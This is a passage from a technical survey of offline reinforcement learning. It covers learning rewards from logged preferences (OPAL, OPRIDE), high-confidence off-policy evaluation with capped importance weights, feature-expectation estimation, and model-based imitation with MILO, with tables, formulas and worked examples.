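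The effect depends on the log. Halfcheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, so their length carries no information, and policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than cloning. The effect also depends on the algorithm. When Shin and colleagues used conservative Q-learning (CQL) on a halfcheetah log from policies of mixed quality, trivial rewards cut the score from 5,603 to at most 1,145. With AWR, the score fell only from 4,138 to 3,935. Li and colleagues therefore recommend training each offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one, to separate the effect of the reward from that of the data.

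### Results on the remaining tasks

On the five logs that passed the check, Shin and colleagues used the true reward to answer OPAL's questions, so the answers had no mistakes. The scores below are averages over three training runs with AWR. A score of 100 matches the policy trained on the true reward, and 0 matches a random policy.

| Task | Random pairs | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement |
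|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 |
| Halfcheetah, random log | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 |

The two mazes took 10 to 15 comparisons and Halfcheetah took 200, both small numbers for a log of a million transitions. Each comparison covers a whole segment, and the log already records how the world responds to actions.

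Shin and colleagues recommend choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement and write that this beat random pairs on all five tasks, but their table shows it for only four. The size of the advantage is also uncertain. When they used an average that gives less weight to extreme runs, the lead on the medium maze shrank from 14.8 points to 0.8. With CQL, ensemble disagreement did worse than random pairs on both mazes (54.8 against 87.0 and 33.1 against 41.1).

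A score of 100 can also be easy to reach. On the random Halfcheetah log, AWR's return with the true reward was only 11, while CQL reached 3,141 on the same data, so matching AWR there does not mean that the robot runs well.

In a user study, six people each compared 100 pairs from the medium maze. Policies trained on 15 of one person's answers had an average return of 119.8 when the pairs were picked at random and 117.3 when they were picked by ensemble disagreement, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. Human answers were good enough to teach the task, but picking pairs by disagreement did not help. Shin and colleagues suggest that 100 pairs were too few to choose from.

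### An orbit that nobody recorded

OPAL can also teach behaviour that is missing from the log. In one experiment, the log recorded a simulated point-mass robot travelling between random points on a 5-by-3 grid. One of the researchers compared segments with the aim of making the robot circle the open maze counter-clockwise. No recorded segment contained a complete orbit, but the trained policy orbited continuously. All six participants in the user study taught the same behaviour.

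This works because the reward model scores short segments of movement. Segments that move left along the top edge or down the left edge fit a counter-clockwise orbit. Offline reinforcement learning can join such segments where they meet, since the log contains each segment even though it doesn't contain the whole route.

Other preferences produced different policies. With 25 chosen comparisons, a robot in the medium maze learned to take a longer route to its goal to avoid a region that the user disliked. In a version of CartPole, Shin and colleagues started from 1,000 random trajectories of 200 steps each. The pole was upright and in view for an average of 23 steps in those trajectories and 111 under the trained policy. A policy trained to spin the pole counter-clockwise did so for 190 steps, compared with 72 in the random trajectories.

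### Safety during and after training

As Shin and colleagues emphasise, OPAL is safe during training because it shows the person recorded behaviour instead of running anything new. But it doesn't calculate a lower bound on the finished policy's value, and it optimises expected return under the learned reward without giving extra weight to bad outcomes. Shin and colleagues evaluated the policies by running them in simulators.

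To supply some of what is missing, a user could estimate the policy's value under each of the ensemble's seven reward models and treat the results like the samples in Bayesian REX or BROIL. However, as with PG-BROIL's 20 rewards, the worst 5% would be a single model. The networks differ only in their random starting weights, so they may all make the same mistake, and nothing ensures that their spread matches the true uncertainty. The user would also have to estimate each value without running the policy, which the next section covers.

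Li and colleagues prove a safety property that doesn't depend on the reward. If the log contains only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within them, then a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm will produce a policy that visits only safe states with high probability. Their list of sufficiently pessimistic algorithms does not include AWR. The result also doesn't cover logs like the one from the medium maze, where the robot had driven through the region the user disliked, so safety depended on learning the right reward.

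### When the learned reward misleads

A reward learned from few comparisons can be worse than no reward. In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested several methods with ten comparisons per task on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They used a different offline algorithm and a log in which only 5% of the data came from a noisy version of a policy written for the task.

| Task | Zero reward | OPAL | OPRIDE |
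|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 57.5 | 10.6 | 59.1 |
| Push over a wall | 81.9 | 7.4 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 34.3 | 45.4 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 6.8 | 78.5 |

On three of these tasks, OPAL's reward led the policy away from behaviour it would have learned with no reward. OPRIDE also did only slightly better than the zero reward on the push task.

One problem Yang and colleagues identify is that disagreement between reward models may concentrate on comparisons between two bad segments, which reveal little about the best policy. OPRIDE instead trains a value function for each reward model and selects the pair of segments for which the estimated differences in long-run value are furthest apart. For example, if one value function gives two segments values of 9 and 2 and another gives them 4 and 6, the differences are 7 and −2, so the pair scores 9. With the same policy training, disagreement queries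 beat random ones on only three of seven tasks, while OPRIDE's queries beat both on all seven.

The other problem is that the policy can exploit errors in the learned reward. OPRIDE reduces this exploitation by discounting future rewards more heavily where the value estimates vary most. Ordinary pessimism may not help, because a maze log can contain thousands of examples of a movement that appears in none of the 15 compared pairs. The reward for that movement is then a guess, even though its consequences are well known.

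*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* separates these two kinds of uncertainty and subtracts a penalty for each. Its method, Sim-OPRL, also collects preferences about trajectories that promising policies produce in a dynamics model learned from the log. On a random Halfcheetah log, coming within 20 points of the maximum score of 100 took 108 comparisons when they were chosen at random, 71 with OPAL's uncertainty-based choice and 50 with Sim-OPRL. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, Sim-OPRL needed 225 comparisons and OPAL needed 642. Both offline methods needed more than a method that could query trajectories from the real environment, which needed 75.

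The best log for OPAL contains good behaviour but also some variety. If the log rarely shows what a good policy would do, the reward and the dynamics are hard to learn for that behaviour. As with Bayesian REX, comparisons provide little information about the reward when every trajectory is optimal.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes many other remedies, including ranked lists instead of pairs, clearer questions and reward models that are harder to exploit. One method, DTR, limits how freely a policy can join pieces of recorded trajectories. Joining pieces produced the orbit, but it can also produce routes that score well only under the learned reward. Other methods learn a policy directly from preferences without a reward model, which leaves no set of rewards from which to calculate a bound.

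### What offline preferences can guarantee

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a more cautious method. It keeps every reward function that explains the answers almost as well as the best one, and chooses the policy

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big(J(\pi;r)-\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu}[r(\tau)]\Big)$$

where ℛ is the set of remaining rewards, J is expected return and μ is a reference distribution, such as the logged behaviour. Comparisons reveal only differences between returns, so the method maximises the policy's worst-case margin over the reference, much like the baseline-regret version of BROIL. If the dynamics are known and the reference value is exact, the policy is at least as good as the logged behaviour with high probability.

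When the dynamics must also come from the log, Zhan and colleagues bound the shortfall against any target policy by

$$\kappa\,C_R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\mathcal N_R/\delta)}{N}}+H r_{\max}\,C_P\sqrt{\frac{\ln(H\mathcal N_P/\delta)}{N}}$$

leaving out constants. N is the number of compared pairs, H is the number of steps, r_max is the largest return and 1 − δ is the confidence. 𝒩_R and 𝒩_P measure the size of the classes of rewards and dynamics models, while C_R and C_P measure how well the data cover the target policy for learning each. OPAL itself has no such guarantee, but *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* proves a similar one for a pessimistic version of it. There, the reward term shrinks with the number of comparisons and the dynamics term with the number of recorded transitions. More comparisons can't make up for a log that is too small.

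The factor κ can be very large. For the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, it equals e^r + 2 + e^(−r) with r = r_max, which is about 150 for returns up to 5 and 22,000 for returns up to 10. If one trajectory is much better than another, people almost always prefer it, so we learn little from their answers about how much better it is. The number of comparisons that suffices grows with κ², so raising the maximum return from 5 to 10 multiplies that number by about 21,000.

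A log can also cover single steps much better than whole trajectories. Suppose a task has ten steps with two actions each, and the logged policy chooses each action with probability one half. The coverage ratio for any single step is then 2. But any particular sequence of ten actions appears on average once in 1,024 trajectories, so the ratio for whole trajectories is 1,024. Zhan and colleagues prove that coverage of single steps is not enough in general, even if the reward is a sum over steps. For example, if a log contains only all-left and all-right trajectories, both actions may be common at every step, but we can't tell from comparisons whether a mixed sequence would be better.

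Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show when single-step coverage is enough. The reward must be a sum over steps, and both trajectories in each pair must come from the same policy, which reacts only to the current state. This rules out the all-left, all-right log but allows the coin tosses. With suitable model classes, the shortfall is then roughly proportional to

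$$H^2\sqrt{C/n}$$

where C is the largest single-step ratio for the best policy and n is the number of comparisons. For 50 steps, a ratio of 2 and a tolerance of 1 out of a maximum return of 50, this gives 12.5 million comparisons, before constants that depend on the preference model. The experiments used far fewer, but the formula has to cover the hardest problems.

These guarantees are also hard to implement, because the worst-case planning step of Zhan and colleagues is computationally hard in general. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, replace that step with a game between a policy and a model. Their method is computationally efficient and still has a bound on the data required, though the bound assumes coverage of whole trajectories. On continuous control tasks, it performed about as well as the best existing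 methods.

Even with good coverage, some goals can take an impractical number of trajectories to learn. Ren and Xie consider tasks in which a trajectory succeeds only if every step does, a natural way to define safety. If the log records only whether each whole trajectory succeeded, the number of trajectories needed can double with every added step, even when the dynamics are deterministic and the single-step ratio is at most 2. For 20 steps, their bound implies that the hardest problems require at least 262,144 trajectories to bring the learner's expected shortfall in success probability below one eighth. Almost every trajectory in such a log is a failure, and the label doesn't show which step caused it. Comparisons would not help either, because a person who cares only about complete success has no reason to prefer one failure to another.

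## Estimating a policy's value from logged trajectories

Bayesian REX evaluates a policy by running it 100 times in the game and averaging the feature totals. A user who has only a log of other policies' trajectories can't do this, but can estimate the average in two ways. The user can work out from single recorded steps which feature totals each action leads to, or reweight whole trajectories so that their weighted average estimates the new policy's. Reweighting can also give a lower bound on the policy's value with a stated confidence, but the data it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

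### Treating each feature as a reward

If the reward were simply one point for every step on the shoulder, a policy's value would be its expected time on the shoulder. A feature expectation is therefore the value of the policy under a reward equal to that feature, and any method that estimates values from a log can estimate feature expectations too. Klein, Geist and Pietquin (2011), in *Batch, Off-policy and Model-free Apprenticeship Learning*, used this fact to replace simulation in apprenticeship learning. Their method, LSTD-μ, is based on the recursion

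$$\mu^\pi(s,a)=\phi(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\mu^\pi(s',a')\Big]$$

The expected feature total after taking action a in state s is the current feature value plus the discounted total from the next state s′ onwards. The log shows which states followed the action, and the policy under evaluation determines the next action a′. The estimate doesn't use the logged driver's next action, so the log can come from a different policy.

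Suppose a car that keeps its lane stays on the road 90% of the time and drifts onto the shoulder 10% of the time, while steering back from the shoulder always works. The policy under evaluation always keeps its lane and always steers back. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected time on the shoulder is x if it starts on the road and y if it starts on the shoulder, where

$$x=0.9\,(0.9x+0.1y),\qquad y=1+0.9x$$

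The solution is x = 0.83 and y = 1.74. Even if the logged drivers steered back only one time in five, the log still records where steering back leads. If they had never steered back, the second equation would be missing.

Larger problems have too many states to give each one its own equation. LSTD-μ then approximates the totals as weighted sums of chosen basis functions ψ, with a matrix of weights Ξ. Klein, Geist and colleagues (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, give the solution as

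$$\Xi=\big(\Psi^\top(\Psi-\gamma\Psi')\big)^{-1}\Psi^\top\Phi$$

Each row of Ψ contains the values of the basis functions at one logged state and action. The matching row of Ψ′ contains their values at the next state and the action that the evaluated policy would take there, and the matching row of Φ contains the reward features. Inverting the matrix takes the most computation, but it only has to be done once for all the reward features.

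Klein, Geist and Pietquin tested LSTD-μ inside Abbeel and Ng's algorithm on a simulated inverted pendulum, using a log from a random policy. They compared it with a version that estimated feature expectations almost perfectly in a simulator. They ran the experiment 100 times, and both versions improved in the same way as the log grew. Errors in LSTD-μ's estimates of the feature expectations therefore made no visible difference, and the size of the log limited the search for a good policy.

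That log contained a wide variety of actions. A log of only the demonstrator's actions provides little information about any others, as Klein and colleagues acknowledge. They use a heuristic that assumes any other action merely delays the demonstrator's action by one step. With this heuristic and about 100 recorded steps, their reward-learning method did as well on a simulated highway as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which had the exact dynamics. The heuristic would be a poor basis for a safety check, however, because it treats swerving into another car as a short delay.

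### Deep successor features

LSTD-μ depends heavily on the choice of basis functions. *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2019) replaces them with a neural network. Successor features are feature expectations that start from a given state and action. Training moves the network's prediction for each logged step towards the right-hand side of the recursion.

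The method uses these estimates in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. If a candidate policy leaves the region covered by the log, the estimates for it become unreliable and the algorithm may not converge. Lee and colleagues therefore start from a cloned policy that is already close to the demonstrator's. They train it to predict both the demonstrator's action and the next state, and use its hidden layers to provide the features.

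On three simple control tasks, the method came close to the demonstrator's performance with about a tenth of the data that LSTD-μ needed. Lee and colleagues then applied it to the records of 17,898 intensive-care patients with sepsis. For each four-hour period, the policy chose one of five dose levels of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The table shows how often each method's preferred dose matched the clinician's in test data.

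| Method | Matching doses |
|---|---|
| Starting policy (cloning with next-state prediction) | 80% |
| Deep successor features | 79% |
| LSTD-μ | 39% |
| Cloning without next-state prediction | 29% |
| Random | 20% |

LSTD-μ and deep successor features started with the same features and the same policy, which had 80% agreement. The deep method kept nearly all of that agreement and also recovered a reward function, while LSTD-μ lost half of the agreement. Without the starting policy, the deep method did not converge.

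Agreement with clinicians doesn't show whether patients would do better or worse, and neither method indicates how large the errors in its feature expectations might be. Lee and colleagues stopped training the network once its loss on held-out steps was small, but those steps also came from clinicians, so the loss doesn't measure errors for doses that clinicians never gave. Small errors also accumulate through the recursion. At the discount factor of 0.99 used for sepsis, a network that misses every target by 0.01 can be off by 1 in its estimate of the discounted total.

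### A lower bound from reweighted trajectories

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate a policy's value with a lower bound that should hold with, say, 95% confidence. They use importance sampling, which gives more weight to logged trajectories that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. If π_b is the policy that produced the log, the weighted return of a trajectory τ is

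$$X(\tau)=R(\tau)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

If the logged driver brakes 20% of the time in some situation and the new policy brakes 60% of the time, the trajectory's weight is multiplied by 3 each time the driver brakes there and by 0.5 each time the driver doesn't. The transition probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel, so the method needs no dynamics model. It does need the logging policy's action probabilities, which a company knows for its own software but has to estimate for a human driver.

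The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's value if the log could contain every action the policy might take. If it couldn't, the estimate is too low on average, because the missing trajectories contribute nothing and their returns can't be negative (Thomas and colleagues scale returns to lie between 0 and 1). A lower bound on the policy's value therefore remains valid in this case too.

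The main difficulty is that a few weighted returns can be enormous. Thomas and colleagues used 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps from mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. The largest possible weighted return was more than a billion, but the largest observed was about 316 and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality subtracts a margin proportional to the largest possible value, so its 95% lower bound on the policy's value was −5,831,000, even though that value can't be below 0.

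Thomas and colleagues replace every weighted return above a threshold c with c. This can only lower the true mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the policy's value. If Ȳ is the average of the n capped returns and V their sample variance, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{value of }\pi\;\ge\;\bar Y-\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

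With c = 100, 95,000 trajectories and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.009. Lowering the cap c shrinks this term but discards more of the return. Thomas and colleagues choose c using a twentieth of the data and calculate the bound from the rest, because the inequality requires a cap that doesn't depend on the data it is applied to. For mountain car, the bound was 0.154, compared with 0.055 for the best existing inequality they tried.

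They also tested the method on a simulator of online advertising, built from a large company's website data. The existing policy earned an average of 0.0765 clicks per 20-step trajectory, and a proposed policy earned 0.086. The 95% lower bound for the new policy was 0.077 with 2 million logged trajectories, just above the existing policy's average, and 0.0803 with 5 million. The website received hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so it could collect this much data fairly quickly, but a surgical robot could not. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, shows that a bound like this can also be used to accept or reject new policies.

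### The horizon problem

Suppose the evaluated policy always takes the same action, and the logging policy takes that action half the time. A trajectory's weight doubles with each matching step and becomes zero at the first mismatch. After 20 steps, only one trajectory in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 matches at every step, and its weight is 1,048,576.

A log of 100,000 trajectories has a 91% chance of containing no match, in which case the estimate is 0. If it contains one match with a return of 1, the estimate is about 10.5, although no policy can have a value above 1. A 95% chance of at least one match requires about 3.1 million trajectories. Reducing the margin from Hoeffding's inequality to 0.1 would require about 165 trillion, compared with 150 runs of the policy itself. Capping the weights doesn't solve this, because nearly all the information is in the rare trajectories whose weights the cap reduces.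 In the mountain car test, Thomas and colleagues derived the evaluated policy from the logging policy by a gradient step, so the two behaved similarly and most weights stayed moderate.

Methods based on the recursion can avoid this growth because they combine steps from different trajectories. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a "plug-in" estimator, which fills in the recursion with averages from the log. For a large number n of trajectories, its variance is approximately σ²/n, where

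$$\sigma^2=\sum_h\mathbb E_{\pi_b}\left[\left(\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s_h,a_h)}{d_h^{\pi_b}(s_h,a_h)}\right)^{2}\text{Var}\big(r_h+V^\pi_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\mid s_h,a_h\big)\right]$$

Here d_h is the probability of being in a given state and taking a given action at step h. The formula uses each step's ratio separately rather than multiplying the ratios across steps. If no ratio exceeds 2, σ² is at most twice the variance of the policy's own returns. Estimating from the log then takes about twice as many trajectories as testing the policy directly, however long the task is.

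This advantage depends on what the state contains. If actions have little effect on later states, the ratio in the example stays at 2. If the state includes a full record of past actions, as a patient's treatment history might, only one trajectory in 1,048,576 reaches the evaluated policy's final state and action, and the advantage disappears. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the general result that using the Markov structure can reduce the best achievable error from exponential to polynomial in the horizon.

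### Approximate bounds for offline learning

Some researchers accept a less strict guarantee to use less data. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, point out that exact bounds from importance sampling need too many trajectories for fields such as robotics. They use the bootstrap, which builds many new logs, each the same size as the original, by drawing trajectories from it at random with replacement. They estimate the policy's value on each new log and take, for example, the 5th percentile of these estimates as a lower bound. The true value may fall below this bound more than 5% of the time, because a small log can misrepresent the full range of outcomes. Niekum, in *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics*, calls such methods "semi-safe".

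Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, tested whether these bounds could show when a policy trained offline was ready to replace an existing controller. The controller was a partly trained mountain car policy that took a random action 30% of the time. In each of up to ten rounds, the learner received 300 new trajectories, trained on 20 and used the other 280 to calculate a 95% lower bound. Radi and colleagues compared three ways of estimating the value:

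- **Weighted importance sampling** divides by the sum of the weights, which makes the estimate less variable but biased.
- **A learned model** estimates the dynamics from the log and runs the policy in that model.
- **A doubly robust estimator** starts from a learned model and uses importance weights to correct its errors.

Importance sampling never detected that a policy had become better than the controller. The learned model and the doubly robust estimator were much more accurate. With one of the training algorithms, both detected the improvement in the fourth round, after 1,200 trajectories in total. Radi and colleagues recommend estimators that don't rely only on the logging policy's probabilities.

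These results are promising, but mountain car is a small problem whose dynamics are easy to learn. They are also averages over 40 runs, so they don't show how often an individual bound was too high. A learned model can assign high confidence to wrong predictions about states missing from the log, and resampling the log won't reveal the error because every copy lacks those states too.

### Current alternatives and their assumptions

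Several newer methods replace importance weights with assumptions about the environment or about the form of the value function.

| Method | Main assumptions | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| Capped importance weights | Known logging policy | Any size of log |
| Bootstrapped fitted Q-evaluation | Values are linear in known features | In the limit of a large log |
| Deeply debiased estimates | The action-value function is smooth | In the limit of a large log |
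| Model-based bootstrap | Finitely many states and actions, with good coverage | In the limit of a large log |

Fitted Q-evaluation solves the recursion by regression, one step at a time. Its bootstrap has to resample whole trajectories, because resampling single steps ignores the dependence between steps within a trajectory. Wang and colleagues instead build a model from the log and use the model to generate new trajectories, so their method can also use fragments of trajectories. In simulations of two small problems, it usually gave narrower intervals than the alternatives. *PERRY* (2025) offers two ways to build confidence intervals from real and synthetic data together.

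Other methods have guarantees for logs of finite size. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes "minimax" intervals of this kind. It also notes that evaluating a policy is easier than finding the best one, because the log has to cover only what the evaluated policy would do. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) proves that the number of trajectories needed can grow polynomially with the horizon H, if the logging policy is known, action values are linear in known features and coverage is good. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number is

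$$n\sim\frac{C_0^5H^7d^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where C₀ measures coverage, d is the number of features and ε is the permitted error. Doubling the horizon multiplies this number by 128. In the example above, going from 20 steps to 40 multiplies the importance weight by more than a million. But H⁷ alone is 1.28 billion for 20 steps, so the theorem mainly shows that exponential growth is avoidable. It doesn't make small logs sufficient.

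Most of these methods also assume that the log contains everything that influenced the logged decisions. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look very ill, but the records don't show this. The drug will appear more harmful than it is, and more records of the same kind won't correct the estimate. Wang and colleagues cite work on confidence intervals that allow for such hidden influences.

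### Adding uncertainty about the reward

When a log contains no rewards, a user can evaluate each feature as if it were the reward and combine the results with a reward posterior. The bound below is a simple illustration of how this could work, not a published method.

Assume that the true reward is w\*·φ and that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the log gives every feature expectation to within e. Let μ̂ be the estimates and μ the true values. Multiply μ̂ by each set of weights sampled from the posterior, and let q be the value at the edge of the worst share α. Unless w\* belongs to that worst share or the feature estimates have failed,

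$$w^*\!\cdot\mu\;\ge\;w^*\!\cdot\hat\mu-e\sum_i|w^*_i|\;\ge\;w^*\!\cdot\hat\mu-e\;\ge\;q-e$$

The chance of at least one of these failures is at most α + δ, whether or not they are independent. If q is 0.30 for the worst 5% of rewards and e is 0.05 with 95% confidence, the combined bound is 0.25 with a failure probability of at most 10%. To keep the total at 5%, a user could allow 2.5% for each failure. A careful calculation would also include a margin for the limited number of posterior samples, as Brown and Niekum's 2017 bound does.

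The amount to subtract depends on the scale of the weights. Bayesian REX normalizes its weights to a Euclidean length of 1, so with 64 features their absolute values can sum to as much as 8, and the amount to subtract rises from e to as much as 8e.

Capped importance weights can supply both μ̂ and e, while LSTD-μ and deep successor features can supply only μ̂. If a feature's total f lies between 0 and 1, applying the method of Thomas and colleagues to f gives a lower bound, and applying it to 1 − f gives an upper bound. Four features require eight bounds, so each can have a failure probability of at most δ/8.

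Poor coverage widens the gap between these limits. If a fifth of the new policy's runs would follow paths that can't occur in the log, the estimates of both f and 1 − f miss those runs. The upper and lower limits then stay at least 0.2 apart, however large the log becomes, and taking the midpoint as the estimate gives an e of at least 0.1. The combined bound therefore penalises unfamiliar behaviour without a separate rule. Like the bounds from Bayesian REX, it applies only to expected return.

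### Two meanings of 95%

The two 95% probabilities in the combined bound mean different things. The 95% for the feature expectations means that if many logs were collected in the same way, the procedure would give correct limits for at least 95% of them, whatever the demonstrator wants. The 95% for the reward is a degree of belief given one set of demonstrations or preferences.

Suppose one person in 100 thinks driving on the shoulder is terrible, and the recorded comparisons never involve the shoulder. A posterior based on an accurate prior gives this view a probability of 1%, so a bound that excludes the worst 5% of rewards may leave it out. For a person who holds this view, the bound could be wrong every time, even with unlimited driving logs. α + δ is therefore a failure rate across people whose wishes follow the prior, not a guarantee for each person. If the prior is wrong, the failure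 rate across people may also differ from α + δ.

### Why the evaluation data must be separate

A learner tends to choose policies that look good in its training data partly by luck. Suppose 100 policies all have a true value of 0.5, and the estimate for each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.75 on average. A confidence bound for a policy chosen in advance doesn't account for this selection. If each of the 100 bounds has a 5% chance of being too high, about five of them will be, and a user who picks the policy with the highest bound is likely to pick one of those.

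Evaluating the chosen policy on trajectories that were not used for training, for selecting the policy, or for choosing features, caps and stopping times removes this bias. An exact reward posterior does not require splitting the demonstrations, because it already describes what they imply about every reward. But, as with BROIL, the bound still needs posterior samples that the optimiser has not used.

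The chance of wrongly passing a bad policy grows with the number of tests, even when each test uses new data. Radi and colleagues drew fresh trajectories for every round so that no policy was tested on data used to train it. But if ten successive policies were all worse than the controller, and each test had an independent 5% chance of wrongly passing one, the chance that at least one would pass is about 40%. Allowing each test a failure probability of 0.5% would keep the total below 5%. The same problem arises when a user keeps adding data and recalculating the bound until it is high enough.

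### The missing combination

No published method appears to combine a reward posterior with feature expectations estimated from logged trajectories and give a high-confidence bound that covers the errors in both. Brown and Niekum came close in 2019 when they defined "high-confidence off-policy evaluation for imitation learning", an early form of the evaluation problem in the section on Bayesian REX. In the 2020 version, Brown and colleagues dropped "off-policy" from the name and evaluated policies with new runs. Niekum's lecture slides cover safe off-policy evaluation and safe imitation learning as separate subjects.

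*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) estimates the reward and the dynamics together from logged demonstrations. The estimated dynamics are those the demonstrator believes in, which may differ from the real ones. With a prior that the demonstrator understands the environment well, the learned policy is more robust. This is a way to find a good policy from a log, but a user would still need a separate estimate of how badly that policy could perform.

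## Planning cautiously from logged data (MILO and ROIL)

Good demonstrations are often scarce while logs of ordinary behaviour are plentiful. A hospital may have records of a few patients treated by its best specialist and of thousands treated by everyone else. The ordinary records show the effects of actions, though not which actions to imitate. A learner can fit a dynamics model to these records and plan with it, but planners tend to exploit the model's errors. MILO plans in such a model and penalises behaviour that the log covers poorly. ROIL instead guards against uncertainty about the demonstrator, and it needs a dynamics model from another source.

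### Imitation inside a learned model

Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, introduced MILO, short for model-based imitation learning from offline data. It uses a small set of the demonstrator's state-action pairs and a large log of transitions, each with a state, an action and the next state. The log can come from a much worse policy. MILO has three steps, none of which needs a given dynamics model or new rollouts:

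1. Fit a dynamics model to the log.
2. Construct a penalty b(s, a) that is high where the log contains little information.
3. Find the policy that best matches the demonstrator inside the model, with the penalty included.

The third step solves

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi}\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big(\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim \hat d^{\pi}}\big[f(s,a)+b(s,a)\big]-\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim D_E}\big[f(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

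Here d̂^π is the distribution of states and actions that the policy visits in the learned model, D_E is the set of demonstrated pairs, and ℱ is a class of candidate cost functions. As in GAIL, an adversary searches for the cost function under which the learner does worst relative to the demonstrator. But here the learner's rollouts come from the learned model, and the penalty is added to the learner's cost.

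In practice, Chang and colleagues train several neural networks from different random starting weights and set the penalty to the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If three networks predict that a car will end up 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 metres from the kerb, the penalty is 0.4.

### What the log has to cover

MILO's guarantee assumes a known limit σ(s, a) on the model's error, measured as the sum of the absolute errors in the next-state probabilities. The penalty is then H·min(σ, 2) for a task of H steps. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

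$$V(\hat\pi)-V(\pi_E)\;\le\;8H^2\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi_E}}\big[\min(\sigma(s,a),1)\big]+2H\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{2n_E}}$$

where V is the expected total cost and n_E is the number of demonstrated pairs. The true cost function, the true dynamics and the demonstrator's policy must all belong to the classes that MILO searches.

The first term averages the model's error over the states that the demonstrator visits, rather than those that the learner visits. This is possible because the penalty is large enough that no policy looks better in the model than it really is. Model error can still make the demonstrator's behaviour look worse than it is, but only where the log contains little data on that behaviour.

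The log therefore has to cover only what the demonstrator does. Jiang and Xie describe this as a general benefit of pessimism. Without pessimism, the data must cover every policy that the optimiser might consider. For problems with finitely many states, covering the demonstrator means that the ratio of the demonstrator's visit frequency to the log's must be finite for every state and action. For continuous problems, Chang and colleagues compare features instead of individual states. If the dynamics are linear in known features such as speed, records at 28 and 32 metres per second help predict what happens at 30, even if the log has no record at that speed.

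When σ is known, a user can estimate the first term without running the policy by averaging σ over the demonstrated pairs. But the worst-case data requirements are very large. With 50 states, four actions, 100 steps and 95% confidence, bringing the first term below 1 takes about 140 billion records of each state-action pair the demonstrator uses. Bringing the second term below 1 takes about 226,000 demonstrated pairs if there are 1,000 candidate cost functions.

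### Results on simulated robots

Chang and colleagues tested MILO on five simulated robots, with a million logged steps for each. They gave it very few demonstrated pairs (100 for the humanoid) because cloning already works on these tasks with one full trajectory. The table gives average scores over five training runs, as a percentage of the demonstrator's.

| Robot | Policy that produced the log | MILO with this log | MILO, log from a policy about half as good | MILO, log from a random policy |
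|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 25% | 95% | 66% | 42% |
| Walker | 45% | 72% | 27% | 23% |
| HalfCheetah | 66% | 96% | 1% | 1% |
| Ant | 40% | 102% | 99% | 21% |
| Humanoid | 46% | 88% | 72% | 8% |

With the original logs, MILO beat cloning on all five robots. It also beat cloning trained on the demonstrations and the log together, which fails because cloning can't tell good actions from poor ones. With one trajectory's worth of demonstrated pairs, MILO reached the demonstrator's level on Walker and Humanoid too. MILO generally performed worse without the penalty.

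The last two columns show how much MILO's score can depend on the log. On HalfCheetah, switching to a log from a weaker policy reduced the score from 96% to 1%, while on Ant a similar change made almost no difference. Chang and colleagues measured these scores by running the policies in the simulator, which a user with only a log can't do.

### When the networks agree on a wrong answer

The guarantee needs a valid limit on the model's error, but disagreement between networks is only a proxy for one. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested this proxy on models that predict features of camera images. Three networks predicted the outcome of a simulated robot pushing a block. For predictions one step ahead, their disagreement ranked the physical errors fairly well, with a correlation of 0.56. Over the longer imagined rollouts that a planner uses, the ranking was close to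 chance.

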